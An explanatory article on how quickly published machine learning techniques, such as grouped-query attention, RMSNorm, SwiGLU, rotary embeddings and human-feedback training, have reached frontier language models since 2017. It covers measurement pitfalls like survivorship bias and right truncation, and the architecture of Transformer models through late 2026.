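# How fast published machine learning techniques have reached frontier AI systems since 2017

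## What an adoption lag is, and how language models are built and run

The adoption lag of a machine learning technique is the time between its first public description and its use in a working system. Grouped-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs while generating text, was described in a preprint on 22 May 2023 and used in Meta's Llama 2 models that July. The lag was longer for human-feedback training, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. It was described in June 2017 as a method for video games and simulated robots, and OpenAI made models trained this way the default on its commercial service in January 2022.

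Forecasters care about the lag because it affects how much warning a breakthrough would give. If new techniques routinely reach the leading systems within a couple of months, a future discovery, even one that replaces today's language models, might be in wide service before rivals or governments had time to react. The usual reply is that only improvements that were easy to add to an existing method have spread that fast. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post last revised in February 2026, gives a rough estimate of how much such changes have achieved. Excluding the Transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) and the right settings for training it, the writer guesses that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have made training less than ten times as efficient in total. The writer still expects a sudden jump if a new paradigm arrives,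 but calls the reading of the history behind that view "a big 'if'" and reports having no experience training such models.

### Starting and stopping the clock

A technique often becomes public more than once, in a blog post, a preprint (a paper put online before peer review) and a conference paper. The measured lag depends on which date is used. The conference version of the grouped-query paper came out in December 2023, so counting from that date would put Meta's adoption of the technique five months before its publication. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, avoided this problem by tracing each innovation to the earliest publication that introduced it, including preprints. Blog posts can come even earlier. OpenAI announced InstructGPT, its version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback, on 27 January 2022 and posted the paper on 4 March.

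A laboratory that invents a technique, or hears of it early, can adopt it on or before its earliest public date, making the lag zero or negative. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) says its models were trained between January and July 2023, which leaves open whether Meta chose grouped-query attention before the technique was published.

An adoption lag also depends on what counts as the same technique. Grouped-query attention generalizes multi-query attention, which the engineer Noam Shazeer described in 2019, according to the short history in *GQKVA* (2023). Counting from 2019 lengthens Meta's lag from two months to four years. Human-feedback training has the same problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that others had already learned a reward function from human feedback and optimized it. They claim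 as their own contribution scaling this approach up to deep neural networks and much harder tasks. The 2017 date is a reasonable start for the version that language models later used, though the idea is older.

An adoption lag can be measured to either first use or default use. First use is the earliest documented use of a technique in a leading developer's model or service. Default use begins when most new leading models, or the standard software libraries, include the technique without any special reason.

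First use takes one team willing to risk a new technique, and that team may use it in only some of its models. Meta used grouped-query attention in the Llama 2 models with 34 and 70 billion parameters but not in the two smaller sizes, and it held back the 34-billion version because it lacked time to test its safety. The technique's first use therefore rests on a single released size. Default use also requires other developers to start new training runs, library maintainers to support the technique, and competing solutions to the same problem to lose out. This can take years, and nobody announces when it is complete. Most modern language models use grouped-query attention, according to both *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) and *HydraHead* (2026), but both papers mention this only in passing and don't count models. They show only that default use came between mid-2023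 and the start of 2026.

First use can also be hard to date, as InstructGPT shows. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says that customers had been trying InstructGPT models for more than a year, which suggests a first use in January 2021. But *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) notes that OpenAI had trained those earlier versions only on examples written by people, without the reinforcement learning that defines the method. The models of January 2022 came from a "similar but slightly different" method, in OpenAI's words. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, later documentation showed that OpenAI trained its model text-davinci-002 by supervised learning on highly rated text and used reinforcement learning only for text-davinci-003. Depending on how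 strictly one defines the method, the first commercial use falls in 2021, in 2022, or with text-davinci-003. When OpenAI wrote that InstructGPT was now the "default", it meant the model that its own customers get unless they pick another, which is a weaker condition than default use across the industry.

### Adoption lag, replication lag and capability lag

People who write that "the lag is only a few months" may mean any of three quantities. The adoption lag is measured for a single technique. The replication lag is the time from one developer's release of a new kind of model to a rival's release of a comparable one. The capability lag is based on scores, usually those of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's product or programming interface. It is how many months earlier a closed model first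 reached the best open-weight model's current score.

Llama 2's adoption, replication and capability lags differ a good deal. Its adoption lag for grouped-query attention was two months. Its chat version, Llama 2-Chat, was Meta's answer to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. The replication lag was therefore eight months, if one accepts Meta's own human evaluations, which put Llama 2-Chat on par with some closed products. The capability lag was a little over a year on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic and professional subjects. The largest Llama 2 scored 68.9, and Google's closed model PaLM had scored 69.3 in the spring of 2022. The capability lag depends on the test, since Llama 2 was nearly level with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on MMLU (68.9 against 70.0) but far behind it on HumanEval, a set of programming problems (29.9 against 48.1).

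A short lag of one kind is weak evidence for a short lag of another. Llama 2-Chat got its conversational behavior from human-feedback training, which was then six years old. Meta therefore caught up with a rival's product in months using a technique that had taken years to reach any product. Open-weight developers can also narrow the capability lag by spending more on training, without adopting anything new.

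### Tokens and the Transformer block

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often a few characters long. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into these tokens. Llama 2's tokenizer has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, splits every number into single digits and uses raw bytes for characters outside its vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each of the 32,000 tokens comes next. To generate text, the software running the model picks one of them, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

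Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is 0 if *p* is 1 and about 4.6 if *p* is 0.01.

Google researchers introduced the Transformer in June 2017, in *Attention Is All You Need*. A Transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks with the same structure. Each block has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward layer.

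Attention moves information from one position in the text to another. For each token the block multiplies the vector by three matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. It then multiplies the token's query with the key of every token up to that point, scales the results, and converts them by a function called softmax into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

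Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of a key. A block runs many of these computations, called "heads", in parallel, each with its own matrices. The formula ignores the order of the earlier tokens, so a Transformer also needs a position encoding, a way of marking each token's place in the text.

The feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately. It expands the vector, applies a simple non-linear function (the activation function) and shrinks the result back to the original length.

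Two smaller devices hold the stack together. Normalization rescales a vector to a standard size, so that the numbers neither explode nor vanish over dozens of blocks. A residual connection adds the input of a step to its output, so that each step supplies a correction to the vector and does not have to rebuild it. With x as the vector that enters the block, a Llama 2 block computes:

h = x + Attention(Norm(x))

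y = h + FeedForward(Norm(h))

and passes y on to the next block. Developers can swap any part of this without touching the rest. Touvron and colleagues describe Llama 2 as a standard Transformer, yet its normalization, activation function and position encoding all differ from those of 2017. Many of the techniques that have spread since then are replacements of this kind.

### Pre-training and post-training

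The numbers in all these matrices are the model's parameters, and the released Llama 2 models have from 7 billion to 70 billion of them. Pre-training sets the parameters by training the model to predict the next token in a large body of text. Llama 2's pre-training used 2 trillion tokens, and the largest version alone took 1.7 million hours of computing on graphics processors, the chips that do the arithmetic.

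After pre-training, a model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, because a likely continuation of a question on a web page may be another question. Post-training changes this, and Ouyang and colleagues describe a three-step method. Hired labelers first wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on them. The labelers then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers scored well with the reward model. The data sets were small, with about 13,000 prompts for the first step, 33,000 for the second and 31,000 for the third, and the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training. Labelers still preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to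 those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Human-feedback training spread more slowly than grouped-query attention, even though it is cheaper to try. A developer can try a post-training method on a model it already has, while an architectural change such as a new activation function normally has to wait for the next pre-training run. The cost of a trial evidently explains only part of the lag. In 2017 no language model was good enough to make human-feedback training worthwhile, and Christiano and colleagues had people compare one-to-two-second video clips of Atari games and simulated robots.

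### Inference, the KV cache and FLOP

Inference is running a finished model, with its parameters fixed, to produce text for a user. A developer pays for pre-training once per model but for inference with every answer, so some techniques exist only to make inference cheaper.

The best example is the KV cache. To produce the next token, each block needs the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. These do not change as the text grows, so the software keeps them in memory and computes only the new token's query, key and value. This saves a lot of arithmetic but uses much more memory. Suppose a model has 80 blocks with 64 heads each, and every key and value is 128 numbers long. Each token then adds 2 × 80 × 64 × 128 numbers to the cache, about 1.3 million. At two bytes per number, the cache for a single conversation of 4,096 tokens, roughly the most Llama 2 can take in, fills 10.7 gigabytes.

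Grouped-query attention shrinks the cache by letting several heads share one key and one value. If the 64 heads form 8 groups, the cache shrinks to 1.3 gigabytes. *TransMLA* (2025) treats ordinary attention as the case with as many groups as heads, and multi-query attention as the case with a single group. Multi-query attention uses the least memory of these variants but is the most likely to reduce quality.

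Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training a Transformer takes six FLOP per parameter per token. For the largest Llama 2 model, that gives 6 × 70 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens, or about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Cottier and colleagues cite an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, about 24 times as much.

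FLOP counts make it possible to compare techniques by how much extra compute would have produced the same improvement. But they miss a large class of techniques that do the same arithmetic on the same chips in less time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention that apparently made some training runs three times as fast.

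## Choosing which techniques to measure

Adoption lags run from weeks to years, so the average depends heavily on which techniques are measured. Starting from techniques everybody now uses leaves out those that never caught on. Among recent techniques, only fast adoptions can be counted, because the slower ones haven't happened yet. Two published catalogues provide ready-made samples for language models, though neither was built to measure lags.

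### Two published catalogues

Cottier and colleagues wanted to know which companies' research the largest language models rely on. They took candidate techniques from *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), including both pre-training and post-training methods. They read the papers on the ten publicly documented models with the most training compute as of June 2023, and recorded which techniques each model used. The ten were PaLM, Gopher, Chinchilla and AlphaCode from Google and DeepMind, LLaMA and OPT from Meta, Megatron-Turing NLG from Microsoft and Nvidia, and the Chinese models ERNIE 3.0 Titan, PanGu-Σ and Yuan 1.0. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 were large enough to qualify, but their developers had published too little about them.

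The resulting list has 26 techniques. Each came at least partly from a company, and each appears in at least one of the ten models. Google contributed 14 techniques, which appeared in about four of the ten models on average (55 uses in total). The averages were similar for OpenAI (5 techniques, 19 uses) and Meta (3 techniques, 13 uses). These averages are well below ten partly because the list includes competing solutions to the same problem. For example, it has four ways of encoding a token's position, and a model normally needs only one.

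Cottier and colleagues relied heavily on judgement when choosing techniques. They dropped weight decay, a standard way of keeping parameters small, because its origin goes back at least to ridge regression, a much older statistical method. They also dropped restarting training from a saved copy when the loss spikes, which PaLM's developers reported doing but others had probably done without reporting it. Cottier and colleagues call their choices "somewhat arbitrary" and ask readers to treat these results with particular caution.

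*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) covers fewer models and more techniques. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to estimate how much compute researchers had needed to develop each technique. He chose Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because they were the most capable open models of their time and their developers had described the training in detail. He also went through their predecessors, the first two Llama generations and DeepSeek-V2. His list has 36 entries, all for pre-training. Of these, 8 concern architecture, 9 concern spreading training over many chips, and the rest concern data, efficiency, scaling laws and training methods. Barnett included work that a developer cited as inspiration, even if the developer hadn't copied it outright.

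The appendix dates each technique and marks the model family that used it. It lists 24 techniques for Llama and 17 for DeepSeek, with five in both: the Transformer, byte-pair encoding (which builds the token vocabulary), rotary position embedding, the AdamW optimizer, and ZeRO, which splits the memory load of training across chips.

The inclusion rules matter because they can leave out relevant techniques. The list of 26 techniques excludes purely academic work, so it omits RMSNorm, a simplified form of normalization that at least three of Cottier's ten models used (Gopher, Chinchilla and LLaMA). Barnett has no such rule, and 7 of his 36 entries come from academia. But he covers only pre-training, which leaves out human-feedback training, one of the slowest cases. He also warns that developers tend to cite their own organisation's work.

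### Twelve lags from Barnett's table

The appendix gives dates from which lags can be calculated, but its marks identify only the model family, so the particular model has to come from other sources. *LLaMA* (2023) lists RMSNorm, SwiGLU and rotary embeddings among its changes to the original Transformer, and reports training with AdamW. Llama 2 added grouped-query attention. Context parallelism and annealing both date from after Llama 2, so Llama 3 is the only Llama model Barnett covers that could have been the first to use them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) has sections on multi-token prediction and on training in 8-bit numbers.

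| Technique | Barnett's date | First Llama or DeepSeek model | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 Jun 2017 | Llama 1 | 2,087 |
| AdamW (rule for updating parameters) | 14 Nov 2017 | Llama 1 | 1,932 |
| RMSNorm (normalization) | 16 Oct 2019 | Llama 1 | 1,231 |
| SwiGLU (activation function) | 12 Feb 2020 | Llama 1 | 1,112 |
| Rotary position embedding | 3 Feb 2021 | Llama 1 | 755 |
| 8-bit numerical formats | 6 Jun 2022 | DeepSeek-V3 | 935 |
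| LLM.int8() (8-bit matrix multiplication) | 15 Aug 2022 | DeepSeek-V3 | 865 |
| Grouped-query attention | 22 May 2023 | Llama 2 | 70 |
| Context parallelism (splitting long texts across chips) | 3 Oct 2023 | Llama 3 | 294 |
| FP8-LM (8-bit training of language models) | 27 Oct 2023 | DeepSeek-V3 | 427 |
| Multi-token prediction (predicting several tokens ahead) | 30 Apr 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 241 |
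| Annealing (ending pre-training on the best data) | 17 May 2024 | Llama 3 | 67 |

The median lag is 810 days, or about two years and three months, and the range is 67 to 2,087 days. Llama 1 and Llama 2 appeared in February and July 2023, and counting to the last day of those months adds a few weeks at most. Llama 3 is dated by its paper of 23 July 2024, but Meta had released smaller Llama 3 models that April, so the 294 days for context parallelism may be too long.

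The 810-day median has several flaws as an estimate of how fast techniques spread. One is that it counts a single DeepSeek decision three times, in three rows about 8-bit arithmetic. Keeping only the latest of these rows lowers the median to 591 days, while keeping only the earliest raises it to 845.

The count also ends with a particular family's first model, though another developer may have used the technique long before. The first five rows all end on the release date assigned to Llama 1, so their lags are the age of each technique on that date. Meta could not have used the Transformer in a Llama model in 2018 because no Llama models existed yet. These figures are upper limits on the time to first use across the industry. For example, RMSNorm was already in Gopher and Chinchilla, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models*.

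The measured lags also depend on the starting dates. The appendix dates rotary position embedding to 3 February 2021, but its preprint came out on 20 April. The earlier date may come from the blog of the method's inventor, Jianlin Su, who was writing about position encodings there before the preprint. Counting from the preprint shortens Llama's lag from 755 days to 679, and the median of the twelve lags from 810 to 772.

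None of the twelve techniques came from the developer that adopted it. Barnett attributes 5 of DeepSeek-V3's 17 techniques to DeepSeek itself. Those need separate treatment, because the lag between a developer publishing its own technique and adopting it can be close to zero, however long the work took. DeepSeek published multi-head latent attention, which compresses the KV cache, together with DeepSeek-V2, and its own version of multi-token prediction together with DeepSeek-V3. It reported its test of fill-in-the-middle training, where a model learns to complete a gap in a text, in the paper on a coding model. The other two took slightly longer. DeepSeekMoE, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised feed-forward layers, reached DeepSeek-V2 after 117 days, and a method for balancing the work among those layers reached DeepSeek-V3 after 121.

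Adding these five to the twelve would cut the median from 810 days to 294, even though techniques would not be spreading between organisations any faster. In-house lags mostly reflect a company's publication policy. They can help answer other questions, such as how long a laboratory keeps a technique to itself, but only if the laboratory reveals when it began using the technique.

### Techniques that went nowhere

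Both catalogues start from finished models and work backwards, so they have survivorship bias and contain no technique that failed. The best evidence on how many failures are missing comes from Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*. The team, mostly at Google, noticed that the most widely used models had adopted few of the many changes to the Transformer that researchers had proposed over three years. They rebuilt more than 40 of these changes in a single codebase and compared each with a standard Transformer of 223 million parameters.

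The researchers kept the training settings fixed and, as far as possible, held either the parameter count or the amount of arithmetic constant. They pre-trained each variant on web text, then trained it further on question answering, summarization and SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. They also trained each variant from scratch to translate English into German. To see how much results varied by chance, they ran the first eighth of pre-training five times per variant.

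Most of the changes Narang's team tested did not meaningfully help. SwiGLU did, lowering the final pre-training loss from 1.838 to 1.789 and raising the SuperGLUE score from 71.7 to 76.0, with no real loss of speed. RMSNorm gave a smaller improvement and ran slightly faster. Mixture-of-experts layers also helped, with nearly three times as many parameters but about the same amount of arithmetic. Apart from such small changes, the improvements tended to come from models that were larger or slower than the baseline, or from techniques invented in the codebase the team was using. This last group suggests that techniques work better in the codebase where they were developed.

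A new technique may need its own settings, so Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies one block repeatedly. Only 2 improved on their initial result, and the best reached a loss of 2.265, still worse than the ordinary Transformer's 2.182 at the same stage. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and the six who replied all confirmed that it was correct. They also argue that a truly useful change shouldn't depend much on settings. This seems a little too strict for judging adoption, since a leading developer will tune its settings around a technique it wants.

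A recent re-test came to much the same conclusion with newer techniques and larger models. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 modifications and an unmodified baseline, which the paper counts as a 20th modification. They trained each at 1.2 billion parameters and scored it on twelve standard tests. Six modifications beat the baseline by more than the usual margin for chance. Only two still did after the Bonferroni correction, which raises the bar because testing 19 changes at once will produce some lucky winners. At 3 billion parameters, training with one of the two, HybridNorm, broke down in all three attempts. That left Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero.

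The headline result depends partly on how strict the test is. Seven promising variants finished training at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. The baseline was run only once, so this is weak evidence that a few real improvements failed the test. The models were also small, and some of the techniques that failed came from researchers who had reported gains in far larger models.

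A passing remark in a paper is poor evidence that a model used a technique. Zhao and colleagues, for example, write that DeepSeek-V3 used hyper-connections, a replacement for the ordinary residual connection. Barnett's 17 entries for that model don't include hyper-connections, and the architecture chapter of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* has sections on latent attention, expert layers and multi-token prediction but none on hyper-connections.

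Zhao and colleagues count about five meaningful improvements among the more than 40 techniques in the 2021 study. If that is close to typical, the median adoption lag across all published techniques is undefined, because more than half never reach a leading model. The catalogues can only show how long successful techniques took to be adopted. That may be the right thing to measure for someone worried about a breakthrough, since a breakthrough works by definition. But nobody can tell on the day of publication which of forty promising papers is the important one, and the time developers spend finding out is part of the lag.

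### Why recent techniques look fast

The other bias is right truncation. A technique published a year ago can appear in a catalogue of adopted techniques only if it reached a leading model within a year. Recent techniques therefore show short lags even if adoption hasn't sped up.

Suppose that every technique eventually gets adopted, that lags are spread evenly between 0 and 6 years, and that the count stops at the end of 2026. For techniques that have been public for *w* years, where *w* is at most 6, the catalogue can include only adoptions with lags of up to *w* years. Those lags average *w*/2 years, and those adoptions make up *w*/6 of the eventual total.

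| Published at the end of | Years available | Average lag in the catalogue | Share of adoptions already visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 3 years | 100% |
| 2022 | 4 | 2 years | 67% |
| 2024 | 2 | 1 year | 33% |
| 2025 | 1 | 6 months | 17% |

A chart of these averages would show the lag falling by six months each year. Readers could easily take it as proof that AI research is spreading faster and faster, and extend the line to zero.

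The twelve lags in Barnett's table follow this pattern. All the techniques from before 2023 took at least 755 days, and all those from 2023 and 2024 took at most 427. But the last model in the table is DeepSeek-V3, released on 27 December 2024, so a technique from October 2023 could not have a lag of more than about 14 months. The older techniques have a minimum lag instead. The first Llama model came out in 2023, for example, so SwiGLU could not have reached Llama in less than three years. The lags would get shorter over time whether or not adoption had become faster, so they are not evidence of a speed-up.

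One remedy is to record only whether a leading model used each technique within a fixed window, say two years from publication, and to leave out techniques less than two years old. In the example above, one third of the techniques from 2020 and one third of those from 2024 were used within two years, so the false trend disappears. Cottier and colleagues did something similar when they compared companies by citations, counting only those from the year of publication and the next three. They note that papers from 2020 onwards still had a shorter window because their data ended in June 2023. A fixed window leaves out the newest techniques, which are often the ones people want to know about, and it can't distinguish a lag of three years from one of ten.

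Survival analysis makes better use of the data. Medical researchers developed it for trials that end while some patients are still alive, and the same method works for techniques still waiting to be adopted. The usual version, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, goes through the observed lags from shortest to longest. At each one it multiplies the share of techniques still waiting by

1 − (number adopted at that lag) / (number still waiting just before it)

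A technique counts as waiting only up to its present age, and after that it drops out of the calculation.

In a hypothetical set of five techniques, leading models adopted three after 1, 2 and 4 years, and the other two are still unused 3 and 5 years after publication. The median lag among the three adopted techniques is 2 years. The survival calculation also includes the unused techniques. The share still waiting falls to 4/5 after one year and to 4/5 × 3/4 = 60% after two. The unused technique aged 3 then drops out, which leaves two, and the adoption at four years halves the share to 30%. Because this is the first time the share falls below one half, the median lag is 4 years, twice the figure for the adopted techniques alone.

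Survival analysis can estimate how long techniques take to be adopted only if the list includes techniques that nobody adopted, so the list has to be drawn from papers rather than finished models. The standard method also treats every unused technique as though it might still be adopted, when many have been permanently replaced by another solution. Analysts can handle that by counting replacement as a separate outcome.

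Neither catalogue includes unused techniques. The closest to a suitable list is from Narang and colleagues, whose modifications were all public by early 2021, whether or not anyone later used them. Of those forty-odd modifications, Barnett's table had only SwiGLU, RMSNorm and, in DeepSeek's version, mixture-of-experts layers when DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly four years later. With so few adoptions, the share not yet adopted would never fall to one half, so a survival analysis could put a lower limit on the median lag but could not estimate it.

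## Normalization, activation, position encoding and attention: dating changes from model reports

If a developer publishes a language model's design, the architecture is the easiest part of the model to date. A technique's date of first use is the date of the earliest report on a model that uses it. Most reports list how the model differs from the standard Transformer or from the developer's previous model. For an open-weight model, anyone can check that list against the released files.

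The method has limits even where reports exist. Details that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's fourth generation of models, does not mention are unchanged from DeepSeek-V3, so anyone who reads only the newest report will miss techniques that the developer kept. Cottier and colleagues found some papers ambiguous about whether a model used a technique. Reports also come out months after the developer settles the architecture, because training happens in between, so the measured lags are slightly too long.

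### Normalization

The 2017 Transformer used layer normalization, or LayerNorm, which dates from 2016. For a vector x of d numbers it computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, then rescales each number:

μ = (1/d) Σ xᵢ

σ = √((1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)²)

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ (xᵢ − μ) / σ + bᵢ

The model learns g and b during training. RMSNorm, from October 2019, drops the mean and the added b, and divides by the root mean square:

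RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ xᵢ / √((1/d) Σ xᵢ²)

If the gain g is 1 and the bias b is 0, LayerNorm turns the vector (1, 3) into (−1, 1), and RMSNorm turns it into (0.45, 1.34). RMSNorm needs less arithmetic and keeps the vector's direction.

Where the normalization sits matters more than which formula it uses. With F as the attention or feed-forward step, the 2017 layout was

x′ = Norm(x + F(x))

and the layout of nearly all later models, pre-normalization, is the one already shown for Llama 2:

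x′ = x + F(Norm(x))

Training sends a correction signal, the gradient, backwards from the model's output to its first block. In the 2017 layout, the gradient passes through every normalization on the way. If each F(x) is about as large as x and unrelated to it early in training, their sum is √2 times as large as x, so normalization divides by √2 and shrinks the gradient on the direct path by the same factor. A model with 12 blocks has 24 normalizations, which leave 1/4,096 of the gradient on that path. The first blocks hardly learn while the last ones get large updates, and training is prone to break down unless it starts with a very low learning rate.

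Pre-normalization leaves the direct path unnormalized. The final vector is the original input plus all the corrections, so the gradient reaches the first block at full strength. Because the vector's magnitude grows as it moves through the blocks, GPT-2 added a normalization after the last one.

OpenAI's GPT-2 paper of February 2019 reports pre-normalization, and GPT-3 kept it in May 2020. The lag depends on which earlier paper is taken as the starting point. Cottier and colleagues chose a September 2018 paper by Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli, the earliest they could find that used pre-normalization in a Transformer, which gives a lag of about five months. Counting from the 2016 computer-vision paper that GPT-2's paper cites as its inspiration gives almost three years. Cottier's team treated the vision paper as a separate innovation because its network had a different architecture.

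Papers differ on the origin of pre-normalization. The paper on Megatron-LM, Nvidia's system for training large models, credits GPT-2 and Google's BERT, but Cottier's team found no explicit mention of the technique in the BERT paper. The team also found that researchers used "pre-normalization" for two layouts, which place normalization on opposite sides of the residual connection. The most thorough analysis that the team knew of appeared in 2020, about a year after OpenAI adopted the change.

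RMSNorm's adoption is easier to date and took longer. The first leading model documented as using it under that name is DeepMind's Gopher, from December 2021, 26 months after publication. Google's PaLM still used LayerNorm four months later. Meta's LLaMA adopted RMSNorm in February 2023, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) included it in its baseline as a standard choice, together with pre-normalization, SwiGLU and rotary embeddings. Adoption was probably slow partly because the gain was modest. Gundlach's team measured an improvement of less than twofold in training efficiency from normalization.

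Query-key normalization took the longest to be adopted. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so it can grow without limit if either vector does. Softmax then puts almost all the weight on one token, and training can become unstable. Normalizing both vectors first prevents this. With RMSNorm and no learned scale, a 128-dimensional vector has length √128, so no score can exceed about 11.3 after the usual division by √128.

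Researchers described query-key normalization in October 2020, but large models were trained without it for years. Alibaba's Qwen3 used it four and a half years later, in spring 2025. DeepSeek-V4 applies RMSNorm to its queries and to its stored keys and values. Its developers say this let them omit QK-Clip, a fix for exploding attention scores that Moonshot AI had needed to train its trillion-parameter Kimi K2. An old technique can become attractive when a developer changes something else, in this case the training algorithm.

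### Activation functions and position encoding

The feed-forward layer of 2017 had two matrices, and its activation function set negative results to zero. SwiGLU, which Noam Shazeer proposed in February 2020, adds a third matrix whose output acts as a gate:

FeedForward(x) = W₂ (Swish(W₁x) ⊙ W₃x)

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number, and Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smooth approximation to setting negative numbers to zero. In LLaMA, the layer is a third narrower so that the extra matrix does not add parameters. In April 2022, 26 months after SwiGLU was published, PaLM became the first leading model to use it. LLaMA followed ten months later.

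SwiGLU now has alternatives, mostly meant to reduce computation. The DeepSeek-V4 report proposes replacing it with a function that needs no exponentials or divisions, because these slow down the chip's main matrix calculations. Kimi's model card for K3, the 2026 successor to Kimi K2, lists a different gated function, SiTU-GLU.

Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, marks a token's place in the text by rotating its query and key. It splits each vector into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. A query at position m turns by mθ and a key at position n by nθ, so position affects their dot product only through the difference m − n. Positions 10 and 7 therefore have the same effect as positions 1,010 and 1,007. Older models instead added a position vector to each token and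 had to learn such regularities from data.

RoPE spread quickly at first. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, used it in GPT-J in June 2021, about seven weeks after the preprint. GPT-J had 6 billion parameters and was not a frontier system, so the first frontier system to use RoPE was PaLM, a year after the preprint.

Some of the newest models have reduced or dropped position encoding. Sebastian Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, says that K3 has none at all and that, as far as he knows, it is the first frontier-level model without it. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, most of K3's layers keep a running memory that fades with each token, which already carries the order of the text. Other models still use RoPE but apply it less widely. DeepSeek-V4 rotates only the last 64 numbers of each vector, and several models use RoPE in layers that attend to nearby tokens but not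 in layers that attend to the whole text.

### Attention and the size of the KV cache

The attention variants differ mainly in how many numbers they store per token. For ordinary, grouped and multi-query attention the cache per token takes

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 in the formula counts one key and one value. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a collection of dated fact sheets, lists a dense 33-billion-parameter model from October 2026 with 52 layers, 56 query heads and 8 key-value heads. With 128 numbers per head and two bytes per number, the formula gives 208 KiB (units of 1,024 bytes) per token, which matches the fact sheet. The table shows how much memory other designs would need in the same model at its full context of 524,288 tokens.

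| Attention design | Stored per token | Full context |
|---|---|---|
| Full (56 key-value heads) | 1,456 KiB | 782 GB |
| Grouped-query (8) | 208 KiB | 112 GB |
| Latent (576 numbers per layer) | 58.5 KiB | 31 GB |
| Multi-query (1) | 26 KiB | 14 GB |

Full attention would need several of the largest current chips to hold one conversation in memory. Multi-query attention, published in November 2019, was the first technique to reduce this memory use, and PaLM used it by April 2022. Grouped-query attention replaced it as the usual choice after Llama 2.

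Multi-head latent attention compresses each token's vector into a single list of 512 numbers and stores that list for all heads to share. Each head reconstructs its key and value by multiplying the list by learned matrices. A separate list of 64 numbers holds the rotary position, because rotating the compressed list would prevent the software from merging the reconstruction with later steps. DeepSeek introduced the method in its own model, DeepSeek-V2, so its lag was zero. Moonshot used it in Kimi K2 in July 2025, 14 months later, which is a more informative measure of the lag.

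DeepSeek has continued to shrink the cache. DeepSeek-V4 merges the entries of several neighbouring tokens into one and keeps the most recent tokens uncompressed in a separate small cache. For a million tokens, this takes about 2% of the memory of a common grouped-query design with 8 key-value heads. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also describes storing numbers in 4 bits and having layers reuse the cache of earlier layers. Excluding the recent-token cache, V4.1-Flash needs 890 bytes per token, 1/437 of what the first DeepSeek model needed, so a million tokens fit in under a gigabyte.

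### What the open models of late 2026 have in common

The 31 most recent complete fact sheets in Raschka's gallery run from 26 August to 23 November 2026. Of the models they describe, 19 use grouped-query attention in at least some layers, 11 use latent attention, and one small research model uses a new design. None uses full multi-head attention. These counts are only a rough guide to the field, because Raschka chooses which models to include and some are updates or derivatives of others.

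Latent attention appears in 9 of the 15 models with more than 500 billion parameters, but in only 2 of the 16 smaller ones. The developers of the large models that use it include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent, Meituan, Mistral and Z.ai (the maker of the GLM series). Meta's 816-billion-parameter model and Xiaomi's trillion-parameter MiMo still use grouped-query attention. Two and a half years after publication, latent attention is common among very large open models but not the default.

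Ten of the 31 sheets list query-key normalization. That is a minimum, because the sheet for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash omits it although the company's report describes normalized keys and values. Four models normalize both before and after each step, which suggests that the placement of normalization isn't completely settled.

### Sparse attention, Muon and new residual connections

Even with a smaller cache, a model still has to compare every new token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation. In September 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek Sparse Attention with an experimental version of DeepSeek-V3.2. It adds a small scoring network, the indexer, which uses little computation to rate all earlier positions for each query. Full attention then runs only on the highest-rated positions, typically about 2,000. The method does not save cache memory on its own, because any token might be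 selected later.

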